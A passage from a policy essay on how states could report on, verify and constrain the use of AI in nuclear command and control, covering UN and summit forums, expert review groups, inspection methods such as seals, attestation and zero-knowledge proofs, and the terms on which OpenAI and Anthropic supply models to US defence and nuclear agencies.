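**The P5 process** is a sensible place to agree on the questions, because it includes the officials who know the answers and they can talk in private. Reviewing the answers there would work badly, since the other four nuclear-armed states are absent and outsiders would learn little of what was said. The five states were also at odds during the 2026 conference. Kimball writes that the American delegation concentrated on China's nuclear build-up and said it had proposed talks among several states on "transparency, risk reduction, and nuclear testing". Kimball thought the offer vague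 and warned that five-sided talks among states with such different nuclear forces could lead to more inaction.

**The military AI summits** took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The Seoul Blueprint is the best document that any of the five bodies has produced, but nobody checks what its endorsers do afterwards. The United States endorsed the Blueprint less than two years before the third summit, but Kimball finds that American, Russian and Chinese support is now lacking. Kimball also finds that the agenda is too wide to deal properly with nuclear command. The summits are a weak basis for a lasting duty because they depend on each host's invitation and each government's enthusiasm.

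**The Geneva exchanges** of 15 to 17 June 2026 were open to the widest range of participants. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly invited all member and observer states, the Red Cross, universities, civil society and industry, and asked for a factual summary for its First Committee. The United States did not attend. India's ambassador told participants that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reports.

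*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a meeting mostly about AI in conventional warfare, such as the Maven system that American forces used to help find targets in Iran. Some participants warned about AI in nuclear command, and many stressed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. The participants largely agreed that they should talk again, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states prepare ideas for the General Assembly in the autumn.

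Three days of general discussion leave no time to examine nine national reports. According to GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum for military AI, but this is likely to be hard because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. A permanent forum would still need a separate nuclear session, because otherwise conventional weapons would probably fill the agenda again.

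### The UN institute's centre and forum

The newest candidate belongs to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva in June 2026 and launched a forum within it on 22 October. According to the centre's website, UNIDIR's staff run the centre with advice from a council, while the forum brings in governments, companies, academics and campaigners. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) calls the forum the first of its kind in the UN system.

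Its early work does not include nuclear reporting. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, gave the forum three tasks: voluntary guidelines for companies, a shared dictionary of AI security terms, and the misuse of AI by armed groups. Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* found Geiss vague about what the forum would do. Geiss did say of nuclear weapons that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", and the centre's areas of work include military command and weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear reporting would therefore fit its subject, but somebody would have to ask for it.

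The institute's main advantage is that rivals tolerate it. All five NPT nuclear powers help fund the institute, according to Berliner Zeitung's *KI im Krieg*, which names Switzerland and Pakistan as supporters of the new centre. Boston 25 News' account could mean that the five fund the centre itself. The listed participants in *RAISE*, UNIDIR's existing roundtable on AI and security, include people from Russia's Diplomatic Academy and the Indian think tank ORF. This tolerance is useful when the United States stays away from one meeting and Russia rejects most of the other states' proposals.

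A research institute cannot compel a government to answer, and one that depends on the nuclear powers for money may hesitate to tell them that their reports are empty. But it could do much of the office work, such as translating each report, printing the answers side by side, noting which questions a state had left blank and keeping the old versions. None of this requires judging whether a state is behaving well. The dictionary would also be useful. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), the head of its technology programme lists it among the centre's first practical products, alongside guidance for national defence strategies.

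### A standing group of experts

Under Kimball's July proposal, the nuclear-armed states would report to a standing group of government experts, discuss the dangers with it and consider further limits. Kimball wants the group to be representative, so it would include people from states without nuclear weapons.

In 2025 the General Assembly created a similar group to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. Its mandate, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, provides for 21 members, whom the UN secretary-general chooses from government nominations for their technical knowledge. They serve in a personal capacity and will hold four two-week sessions between January 2027 and September 2029. They are to seek consensus, but any expert who disagrees can put a separate view in the report. The resolution creating the group passed by 170 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions,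 so at least five of the nine nuclear-armed states either supported it or did not vote.

The rule on separate views is worth copying. In an ordinary UN group of government experts, a single member can block the whole report. If members could record separate views, a Russian objection to one paragraph would appear next to it, and the rest of the report would still be published.

It is harder to choose between experts who speak for their governments, as Kimball suggests, and experts who speak for themselves. An official from Strategic Command or the Russian general staff could answer questions about a report, which an independent engineer could not. But an official will rarely criticise an ally's report and never their own. A group for AI in nuclear command could combine the two:

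- Each nuclear-armed state that files a report sends an official to present it and take questions.
- Twelve to fifteen experts, serving in a personal capacity, read the reports, ask the questions and write the summary.
- The experts meet in private, and publish only what was already in the reports and their own recommendations.
- UNIDIR acts as the secretariat.

A state that files no report would have no official present when the experts discuss its neighbours, which gives it a small reason to take part. All nine nuclear-armed states could join without anyone having to settle their status under the NPT.

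The verification group should not take on this job too, because its listed topics are warheads, nuclear material and delivery vehicles, and its members will have been chosen for their knowledge of those. Creating a new group by resolution would require a vote, and six nuclear-armed states voted against the last resolution on AI in nuclear command. States could avoid a vote by creating the group in the declaration and inviting the UN institute to host it. The United States, which rejects international control of AI, would find the group easier to accept if it could ask questions and make recommendations but not set standards.

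### How often to meet, and who may change the definitions

Five years between reviews is too long, because the wording of national commitments can change in that time and software changes even faster. The United States reworded its promise of human control three times between the NPT conferences of 2022 and 2026, and nobody at any meeting asked why.

Annual meetings would be too frequent, because officials would soon be repeating the previous year's text. A reasonable compromise is a full report and a meeting every two years, with a one-page update in the year between that answers only the last question, on what has changed. Parties to the nuclear ban treaty already meet at about this pace. They met last week and, according to Jiji Press, will meet again in November 2028. The declaration itself should set the schedule, rather than leaving it to national law, since the United States may soon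 require its own nuclear report to Congress half as often.

Some events should bring the experts together sooner:

- A false warning or an AI fault changes the readiness of a state's nuclear forces.
- A state begins to use AI for a function that it had reported as excluded.
- A state weakens its published promise, or declines to repeat that it has no automatic launch system.
- Researchers discover a serious flaw in a type of model that several states may be using.

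The first of these could discourage disclosure, because a government may prefer not to admit a false alarm if doing so leads to an international meeting. The early meeting should therefore be private and limited to technical staff, and the state that had the accident should present its account first. Aviation authorities have learned that pilots report more mistakes when they do not expect punishment. In the other three cases, any three participating states could request a meeting after giving the state concerned 30 days to answer in writing. The Pentagon's proposed incident programme would help with disclosure, because a government can only report faults that its staff have recorded.

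Another difficulty is that the declaration's definition of AI could become outdated. In 2022, it would have seemed sensible to define AI as "a model that makes recommendations to an operator". That definition would miss an AI agent that decides by itself which missile fields a satellite should look at next, because the agent makes no recommendations, even though it determines what the warning centre sees.

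The experts should be able to fix such a gap without reopening the whole text. The promises would stay in the declaration, where only governments could change them, and the definitions would go in an annex. The experts would propose new wording for a definition, which would take effect after 90 days for every state that had not objected. An objecting state would keep the old definition and say so in its report. No amendment could narrow an existing promise unless all participants agreed, because otherwise a few states could escape a commitment by changing a definition. Companies could advise on how the technology had changed but should have no vote, since some of them would be selling the systems in question.

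Russia might like a standing procedure for agreeing on definitions more than its voting record suggests, because the procedure would address its complaint about undefined terms. If Russia objected to every draft, the other states would at least learn that undefined terms were not its real objection.

### The advantage of being vague

If reports are voluntary, a government that lists specific uses of AI invites press coverage and opposition from legislators, and gives an enemy something to study. A government that writes only that "humans remain in full control of our nuclear weapons" avoids these consequences and gets the same credit for taking part.

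In nuclear reporting, openness did not spread from the states that practised it. In 2014 the P5 filed NPT reports under common headings they had agreed. The United States, the United Kingdom and France gave figures for their stockpiles, but China gave none. In 2021 the United Kingdom announced that it would stop publishing how many warheads it had available for use.

Part of the answer is that those common headings let each state decide how much to write under them. In the 2014 reports, a state could write a paragraph about its peaceful intentions where it should have given a number. Fixed questions make evasion easier to see. If China answered "withheld" for six functions and the United States for one, the difference would appear in a single row of a table, and a diplomat could ask about a particular function.

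States can also reward fuller answers. Those that answered for every function could meet in a closed session to share more detail, such as how they test their warning software or train officers to challenge it. A state that gave vague answers would be excluded until it improved its report. The United Kingdom and France might value these sessions, since neither has the resources to discover every failure for itself. The incentive would be weaker for Russia or China, which may care more about hiding their own systems than about learning from others.

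A binding duty to report would not prevent vague reports either, because a vague paragraph can satisfy a legal obligation as easily as a political one. But reports that answer fixed questions put a government on record. An official who has written that no AI selects targets during a war has to persuade colleagues who know about that public statement before introducing a system that does. In a closed state, those colleagues may have little power, and nobody outside will hear the argument.

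## Can human control be verified?

However detailed a national report is, other governments have only the state's word that it is true. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of one another's nuclear weapons. But "human control" bundles together several claims, and some are much easier to check than others:

| What a state might claim | What a verifier would have to establish | What could still be wrong |
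|---|---|---|
| People must authorise a launch | Orders require it, crews train for it, and the equipment does not work without them | The state could have a second, secret procedure |
| AI is physically separate from launch systems | No cable, radio link or portable drive carries data from AI to launch equipment at any site | Staff could add a link after the visit, or use a site that nobody declared |
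| AI advice does not decide the outcome | Leaders and staff would reject the advice if it were wrong | People may behave differently in a real crisis |

Procedures are the easiest to verify because a host can show them to visitors. It is harder to verify that AI is separated from nuclear systems, because the verifier has to establish that no connection exists, and one overlooked cable would make the claim false. The influence of AI advice is harder still to verify, because it depends on what people would have done if the advice had been different.

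In an example from *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a leader approves a launch, but software has supplied everything the leader knows. An inspector who watched the approval could still correctly report that a person had authorised the launch.

Watching more exercises would not help much. Suppose the AI is right in 97 of 100 assessments. Staff who accept everything agree with it 100 times, and staff who catch every error agree 97 times. A foreign observer who watched 30 exercises could expect to see about one in which the two groups would behave differently. The host could plant more errors, as it should in its own tests, but the observer would then learn which false signals fool the system. To support this claim, a state can probably offer others only a statement that it runs tests with planted errors.

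### Why states refuse access

In principle, a state can prove almost anything about its weapons by giving inspectors unlimited access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom do this because inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating can usually also see how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the agreement.

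Coe and Vaynman express the need for transparency as a formula. A state has no reason to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt to cheat, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within a given period, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can use these savings to reward compliance. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and δ makes future gains and losses count for less than present ones. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

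Building a secret missile force is slow and expensive, so λ is small and k is large. Installing a forbidden program is quick and cheap, so inspectors would need a better chance of detecting it, but software is harder to detect than missiles.

However, the gain from cheating, G, may also be small. Software that shortens an attack assessment by two minutes would change the balance of power less than a hundred hidden missiles would, so a promise about it could hold with weaker monitoring. An automatic launch system could bring a larger gain, but a leader who wants to use it to deter other states has to tell them about it.

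A state can safely give inspectors only limited access. If deterring cheating requires more transparency than that, no arrangement of inspections will produce an agreement.

Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest case of weapons inspections also threatening a leader's security. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, and was also trying to overthrow him. Inspectors had to see the palaces where he lived, because they were large enough to hide weapons work. They also had to question the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal protection. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive visits. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence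 of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Negotiators of the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, found a way to verify compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Its later proposal allowed continuous monitoring at a single factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the remaining risk tolerable.

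A nuclear warning centre, like Saddam Hussein's palaces, is a more sensitive place to inspect than a missile factory. To check what an AI tool does there, an inspector would want to feed it test data, and the results would show which launches it misses. Governments can be as reluctant to reveal weaknesses as strengths. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed the "bareness of the cupboard" to its ally France as well as to its enemies. A government that has hinted at advanced AI in its command system might refuse inspections for a similar reason, because they could show that the system is less advanced than it implied.

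A neutral inspectorate could in theory see everything and report only whether the state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and free of spies, and governments have good reason to suspect spying after the UN weapons inspections in Iraq.

### Software that looks the same and changes overnight

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), argues that civilian uses of a technology complicate arms control in two ways. Inspectors may be unable to tell the military version from the civilian one, and the technology may be so embedded in ordinary industry that inspecting it exposes everything around it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates both problems with Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missile silos and fermenters. A silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines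 or germs for a weapon, often in a factory full of trade secrets.

AI in nuclear command has both problems, except that the secrets are military rather than commercial. The same model could summarise foreign newspapers in one office and rank strike options in the next, and the two uses might differ only in a page of instructions and the documents the model can open.

Physical weapons sometimes have a signature that identifies them conclusively. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside but carried a different number of warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how a detector told the missiles apart by their neutron emissions, but they know of nothing comparable for AI. Researchers can trace some of the internal workings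 of a model, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", even with highly intrusive inspections. Satellite images cannot show what software a computer is running. An inspector would have to read the running code, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Even if the inspector understood the code correctly, the finding would be out of date as soon as a technician replaced the program.

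Lin's argument is very strong against a clause such as "no AI in attack assessment". It is much weaker against a promise that two people must authenticate an order, or that no cable joins two rooms, because an inspector can check much of this without reading code. A declaration should therefore consist as far as possible of commitments about procedures and hardware, and accept that the rest must be taken on trust.

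### Three inspections or seven

Verification is never perfect, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both sides therefore accepted that some on-site inspections were necessary. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

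Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose, for example, that there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3% chance of visiting the right one under the Soviet offer and a 7% chance under the American one. Picking the most suspicious tremors would improve those odds, but seismology could not determine what chance of detection was enough. That depended on how much each government feared cheating or spying, and on what its own hawks would accept.

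Besides the gap of four visits, the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have required inspectors.

Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests also had a real technical argument. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Whether it could do this in secret depended on the geology, the digging and the other traces it would leave, and each side emphasised the assumptions that suited it. The equivalent for AI would be a second computer hidden behind the one shown to inspectors. Someone can always describe such a trick, and opponents of an agreement can treat each one as proof that the agreement is worthless.

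### The chance of finding a breach

Suppose a state declares 40 nuclear command and warning sites and has connected AI to launch equipment at two of them. Inspectors choose eight sites at random each year. They miss both offenders only if both are among the 32 sites they do not visit:

(32 ÷ 40) × (31 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.64

They therefore have about a 36% chance of visiting at least one offender. They may still fail to recognise the breach, or find that the staff have restored the permitted software or removed the link before they arrive. The five-year figures assume a new random choice every year and a breach that continues throughout:

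| Assumption | Chance of finding a breach in one year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors recognise every breach they visit | 36% | 90% |
| They miss half of the breaches they visit | 19% | 65% |
| They miss half, and staff hide the breach before half of the visits | 10% | 40% |

The inspectors would have to visit 27 of the 40 sites in a year to have a 90% chance of visiting an offender. If the AI were at an undeclared forty-first site, they would have no chance of visiting it.

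False accusations are the other danger. If inspectors wrongly report a breach at 5% of the honest sites they visit, a compliant state has about a one in three chance of being falsely accused each year. That is higher than the 19% chance of catching a state that does cheat, if inspectors miss its breaches half the time. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies. Any finding should therefore lead first to a second visit or a private explanation.

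Whether 36% is enough depends on the promise. It might deter a government if cheating would only slightly speed up its paperwork, but a senator who distrusted that government would point to the other 64%.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder to reach. The argument is about monitoring the training of advanced AI models, but it applies at least as well to monitoring command posts.

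Suppose a state gives monitors a daily record of every time its officers authenticate a test message, to show that people approve each one. With good analytical software, the monitors could also work out shift patterns, equipment failures and the nights when the post is short of staff. They could also store the data and learn more from it as the software improves. The state realises this, so it provides only yearly totals. These would not reveal a single night when a program approved the messages by itself, so the monitors ask to visit the post, and the state's fear of spying grows again. At each stage, domestic opponents can use the remaining doubt to demand more.

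This mechanism is plausible, and Daley supports it with historical examples, but it does not always operate. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory made agreement easier because inspectors could use it to answer one question and learn little else. Daley wants monitoring systems to have this quality, which the article calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check what a device collected, what the monitors kept and what they passed on. Nobody has yet shown that this would work for AI against the intelligence services of a major power.

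The history of arms control gives some grounds for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest systems for monitoring non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans had no known major failures, though undetected violations would not appear in this record. But these systems all replaced weaker ones, some of which failed badly. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which governments then strengthened.

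Jane Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control between adversaries identifies conditions in which rivals accept light monitoring. States that have relied on an informal understanding may write it down when political change in one of them makes the future less certain. The current understanding on human control is similarly informal, since it rests mostly on matching statements that a new leader could drop.

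### Demonstrating a procedure

A crew at work is the easiest thing for a signatory to show. It could invite officers from the other signatories to a training centre and let them pick one of several crews at random. The crew would receive a dummy launch message with invented codes and authenticate it while the visitors watched. In a second run, one crew member would refuse, and the visitors would see whether the equipment stopped. In a third, the message would lack a valid human authorisation.

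A modest precedent dates from the end of 1999, when governments worried that computers would misread the year 2000 and produce false warnings. Russian and American officers watched missile-launch data together at a base in Colorado until the danger had passed. The United States chose what data to share, so the Russians did not need access to the American warning centre.

A demonstration proves that the procedure exists and that at least one crew knows it. It also makes the procedure awkward to deny later, because foreign officers have seen it used. But the training equipment may differ from the real equipment, and the state could have another way to launch. A demonstration would also show almost nothing about the president's advisers, because no government is likely to include them.

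### Managed access to hardware

Inspectors would have to visit sites to check that AI is separate from launch systems. Under managed access, the host country decides how inspectors may examine a site but cannot simply refuse to answer their questions. American and Russian inspectors worked this way under New START, counting the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design.

At a command post, the host could cover the screens and remove secret papers. The inspectors would then:

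1. choose a launch console at random from a numbered list;
2. follow every cable that leaves it to the next machine or to the wall;
3. look for radio transmitters and check that any one-way link points in the declared direction;
4. put seals with unique, photographed patterns on the unused ports;
5. return without much notice to see whether anyone had broken a seal.

Each side would suspect the other's tools. The host might fear that a cable tester brought by the inspectors contained a bug, and the inspectors might fear that a tester supplied by the host would hide a link. The host could supply two identical testers, and the inspectors could pick one to use and take the other home to dismantle.

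This method suits the air gaps and one-way links that states could build as firebreaks. It could show that one console had no visible connection to an AI system and that nobody had used the sealed ports since the last visit. But it would not reveal a chip hidden inside permitted equipment or a portable drive plugged in elsewhere.

Missile crews would be easier to inspect than submarine crews. A state will not let foreigners trace cables on a submarine that is about to go on patrol. It might instead offer one in long-term maintenance, but that submarine's equipment may differ from the rest of the fleet's.

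### Sealed and attested devices

A technique called attestation partly solves the problem of software that changes after an inspection. When a computer loads a program, a security chip can calculate the program's fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves the chip. An inspector can then compare the fingerprint with that of the approved program without reading the code again.

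Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply a more ambitious version to AI chips in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. A second processor sits next to the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and reports on what the chip does. It could also block forbidden programs, and the device disables itself if someone tampers with it.

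Rivals would have to trust the device itself. They could design it together and justify every choice to each other, or each could supply part of it. In one arrangement, all data would pass through two security processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their results differed. The device could also sit inside two nested enclosures, one built by each bloc.

The factory also needs monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. Someone who slipped 1,000 faulty devices into production would then have a 63% chance of being caught. This sampling rate suits data centres, but it is weak for nuclear command, which might need only a few dozen devices. Someone who slipped in 50 faulty devices would have only about a 5% chance of being caught. States could compensate by testing half of such a small batch.

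The paper also covers military systems, where states might want to prove, for example, that their drones need a human in the loop. If the devices only reported, either side could stop reporting at any moment, though the arrangement could last if both sides valued it and could respond in kind. Devices that enforced the rule would give a stronger guarantee. Aarne and Petrie call this idea speculative and leave two large questions open: how to turn such a commitment into rules that a chip can check without revealing other facts about the system, and how to stop a military from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war begins.

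No state will accept a foreign-designed part that can disable its nuclear launch equipment, because a fault or an enemy could then disarm the state. Only a device that can report but not intervene has any prospect of being accepted. Such a device could confirm that a program waited for an approval signal before continuing, but not that a person sent the signal or understood what they were approving.

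### Proofs that reveal only compliance

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped. If you were guessing, the chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

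Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, adapted zero-knowledge proofs to nuclear weapons so that inspectors could confirm that an object is a real warhead of a certain type without learning its design. Inspectors send neutrons through the object onto a set of detectors, which the owner has secretly preloaded with counts. If a real warhead should add 300 counts at one detector, the owner preloads 700, and if it should add 450 at the next, the owner preloads 550. A real warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, apart from random variation, while a fake leaves some too high or too low.

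The inspectors randomly choose which preloaded set to use on each object, so the owner cannot prepare a special set for a fake. The main advantage, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, is that sensitive information "is never measured and so does not need to be hidden". *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes a September 2014 exercise in which specialists in radiation instruments, cryptography and arms control reviewed the proposal.

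*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies the mathematics to records. It proposes a way to track warheads and prove that a state is within its treaty limits without revealing sensitive details. Part of the method is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A state publishes a string calculated from a document and a secret random number. Nobody can read the document from the string, and the state cannot alter the document later without detection.

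States could start using cryptographic commitments to help verify human control almost immediately. A state might leave the text of its order banning AI from target selection out of its national report to keep it secret. It could still publish a cryptographic commitment to the text on the day the order took effect. If a dispute arose years later, it could show the order to a few cleared experts, who could check it against the commitment to confirm that it was the original. This would cost almost nothing and expose no equipment.

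A state could also keep a log of its launch exercises and prove, without revealing the log's contents, that every recorded launch order had valid signatures from two officers. But this wouldn't prove that the log is accurate, because a log contains only what someone put in it, whereas a neutron test of a warhead measures the object itself. The proof would still be valid if the state left out an exercise or gave both officers' signing keys to a program.

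### Monitoring the computing power that trains AI

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements concerns the training of AI systems rather than human control of nuclear weapons. Daley's main example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. Such a run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity and cooling. Baker thinks that, with substantial preparation, checks built into the chips could make verification no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

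None of this would reveal what happens in a nuclear command post. A trained model can run on far less equipment than training it required, in some cases on a single server. A state could train a model openly, comply with every limit on computing power, and then carry a copy into a warning centre on a portable drive. Likewise, inspectors who found no AI near a launch console would learn nothing about a company's next model. A declaration on nuclear command should therefore not wait for an agreement on computing power or depend on one.

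The two tasks also attract different objections. In a July paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that American and Chinese policy wrongly treats it as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. This is a serious objection to a limit on training, but it has less force against a promise that two people must authenticate a launch order, because that promise does not require anyone to count AI.

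*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that it is useful to learn which nuclear methods will not work for AI, though critics often reject the comparison because the technologies are so different. Neutron detectors have no equivalent for software, but the practice of jointly testing verification methods before signing an agreement may transfer better.

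### Joint trials before an agreement

The Group of Scientific Experts is the model for such tests. Governments set it up in Geneva in 1976, when a complete test ban was still far off. Its members worked out how to exchange and compare seismic records, and held large international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. They did not negotiate the ban themselves, but negotiators built their results into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, but its monitoring network, which has roughly 300 stations according to Baker, has operated for years.

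Daley considers the group an imperfect model because it took two decades and could rely on existing arms control institutions. An AI version would need to finish a round of tests in months and repeat them as the software changed. It could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

The best place to start testing verification methods would be a mock command post with ordinary computers and invented codes. Nobody would have to reveal a real secret, so the conflict between transparency and security would hardly arise. One team would hide breaches in the mock post, such as a concealed radio link, an altered program that presents the fingerprint of the genuine one, or a program that holds an officer's key. Teams from several countries would search for them with seals, attested devices and cryptographic logs. The organisers would record how many breaches each method found, how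 long it took, how often it reported a breach where there was none, and what the searchers learned that they were not supposed to know.

They would have to repeat this test many times. If the searchers found 15 of 30 hidden breaches, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Daley recommends publishing such ranges, disclosing who paid for the tests and having independent teams repeat them. Details of the most successful tricks would go only to a panel that all sides trust, because publishing them in full would show others how to cheat. Governments would still argue about whether a 50% chance of detection was enough, but it would be harder for anyone to invent a new technical objection each time they came close to an agreement.

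Kimball has called for technical talks among the nuclear-armed states on firebreaks, and these trials would give the talks something practical to do. A declaration could include this commitment:

> At least once every two years, each of us will show the others how our crews authenticate a launch order. We will publish cryptographic commitments to our orders on human control. We will jointly test methods for checking that AI is separate from launch systems, and decide within four years whether to use any of them at real sites.

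The states that disclose least are likely to be the most resistant to crew demonstrations. China might agree to the trials before the demonstrations, since a foreign visitor to a mock command post would learn nothing about China's own. North Korea and Israel might refuse both. The wording includes no promise to verify how much a leader relies on AI advice, because no method here can do that.

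## What AI companies could be asked to do

A government can immediately set conditions on the AI it buys, while it may be years before states can inspect one another's command posts. The United States gets its most capable models from a few private companies. More is known about their contracts than about those of any other country's suppliers, partly because one of the companies sued the Pentagon in 2026.

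### What the developers supply

The three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear warheads use OpenAI's models. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January 2025 that it would install them on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. By August, Venado was running them on a classified network, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile (*NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, 2025). OpenAI says Los Alamos shares Venado with the Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

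In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI promises a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice from researchers who hold security clearances. This suggests that OpenAI has some say over individual projects. Outsiders cannot tell from the phrase whether OpenAI would accept a project to simulate an ageing warhead but refuse to help rank targets.

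Anthropic's models have been just as close to nuclear work. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks and in the national laboratories. Defence agencies used its model, Claude, for intelligence analysis and simulation. In March 2026 the NNSA told its teams to pause any work that used Anthropic's AI (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

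None of this puts a commercial model in a warning centre or a launch chain. The laboratories maintain the weapons, while Strategic Command plans and directs their use. But Shanahan worries that AI could enter nuclear assessments by hidden routes, including intelligence analysis.

Anthropic has also worked with the NNSA on a different problem, keeping ordinary users from getting help to build a nuclear weapon. In 2025 they developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the agency supplied a list of warning signs and helped check the results on more than 300 invented prompts. Anthropic reports 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and has used the classifier on real Claude conversations.

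A safeguard that could stop a stranger from learning how to build a weapon is sensible, but it has almost nothing to do with nuclear command. The danger in a command system is that an authorised officer gets a bad answer to a legitimate question. A declaration should address the two risks separately, or companies will be able to cite their work on the first as proof that they have dealt with the second.

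### What the terms cover

The public usage policies of both companies barred customers from developing nuclear weapons in 2025. Their military customers have separate terms, which differ mainly in how much control the company keeps:

| | Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | No domestic surveillance; no independent control of weapons, or of other high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a human |
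| Who runs the model | The Pentagon or its contractors | OpenAI, through a cloud service |
| What the company can see | Not the prompts | Enough to run its own filters, with cleared staff involved |
| What the company can change | Nothing, once the model is in use | Its filters |
| Remedy for a breach | Contractual only | Termination of the contract, besides the filters |

Neither set of limits mentions nuclear weapons. The published clause in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) probably bars a model from ordering a nuclear strike, because US policy leaves that decision to the president. It would not stop a model from assessing an attack or drafting the president's options. The clause depends on what "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires. OpenAI says the current rules will continue to apply under the contract even if the government relaxes them. But the published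 wording gives a date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, not for the other rules, so a future administration could dispute OpenAI's reading.

OpenAI's technical safeguard has a similar gap. The company argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons need a model on board, and OpenAI provides only a cloud service. That argument is reasonable for drones, but a planner can still use the cloud service to produce a list of nuclear targets. The argument also does not cover the Venado models, which run on the laboratory's own supercomputer.

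### A quarrel about who sets the limits

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". It wanted similar terms from four leading developers, including for weapons development, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in combat without human supervision.

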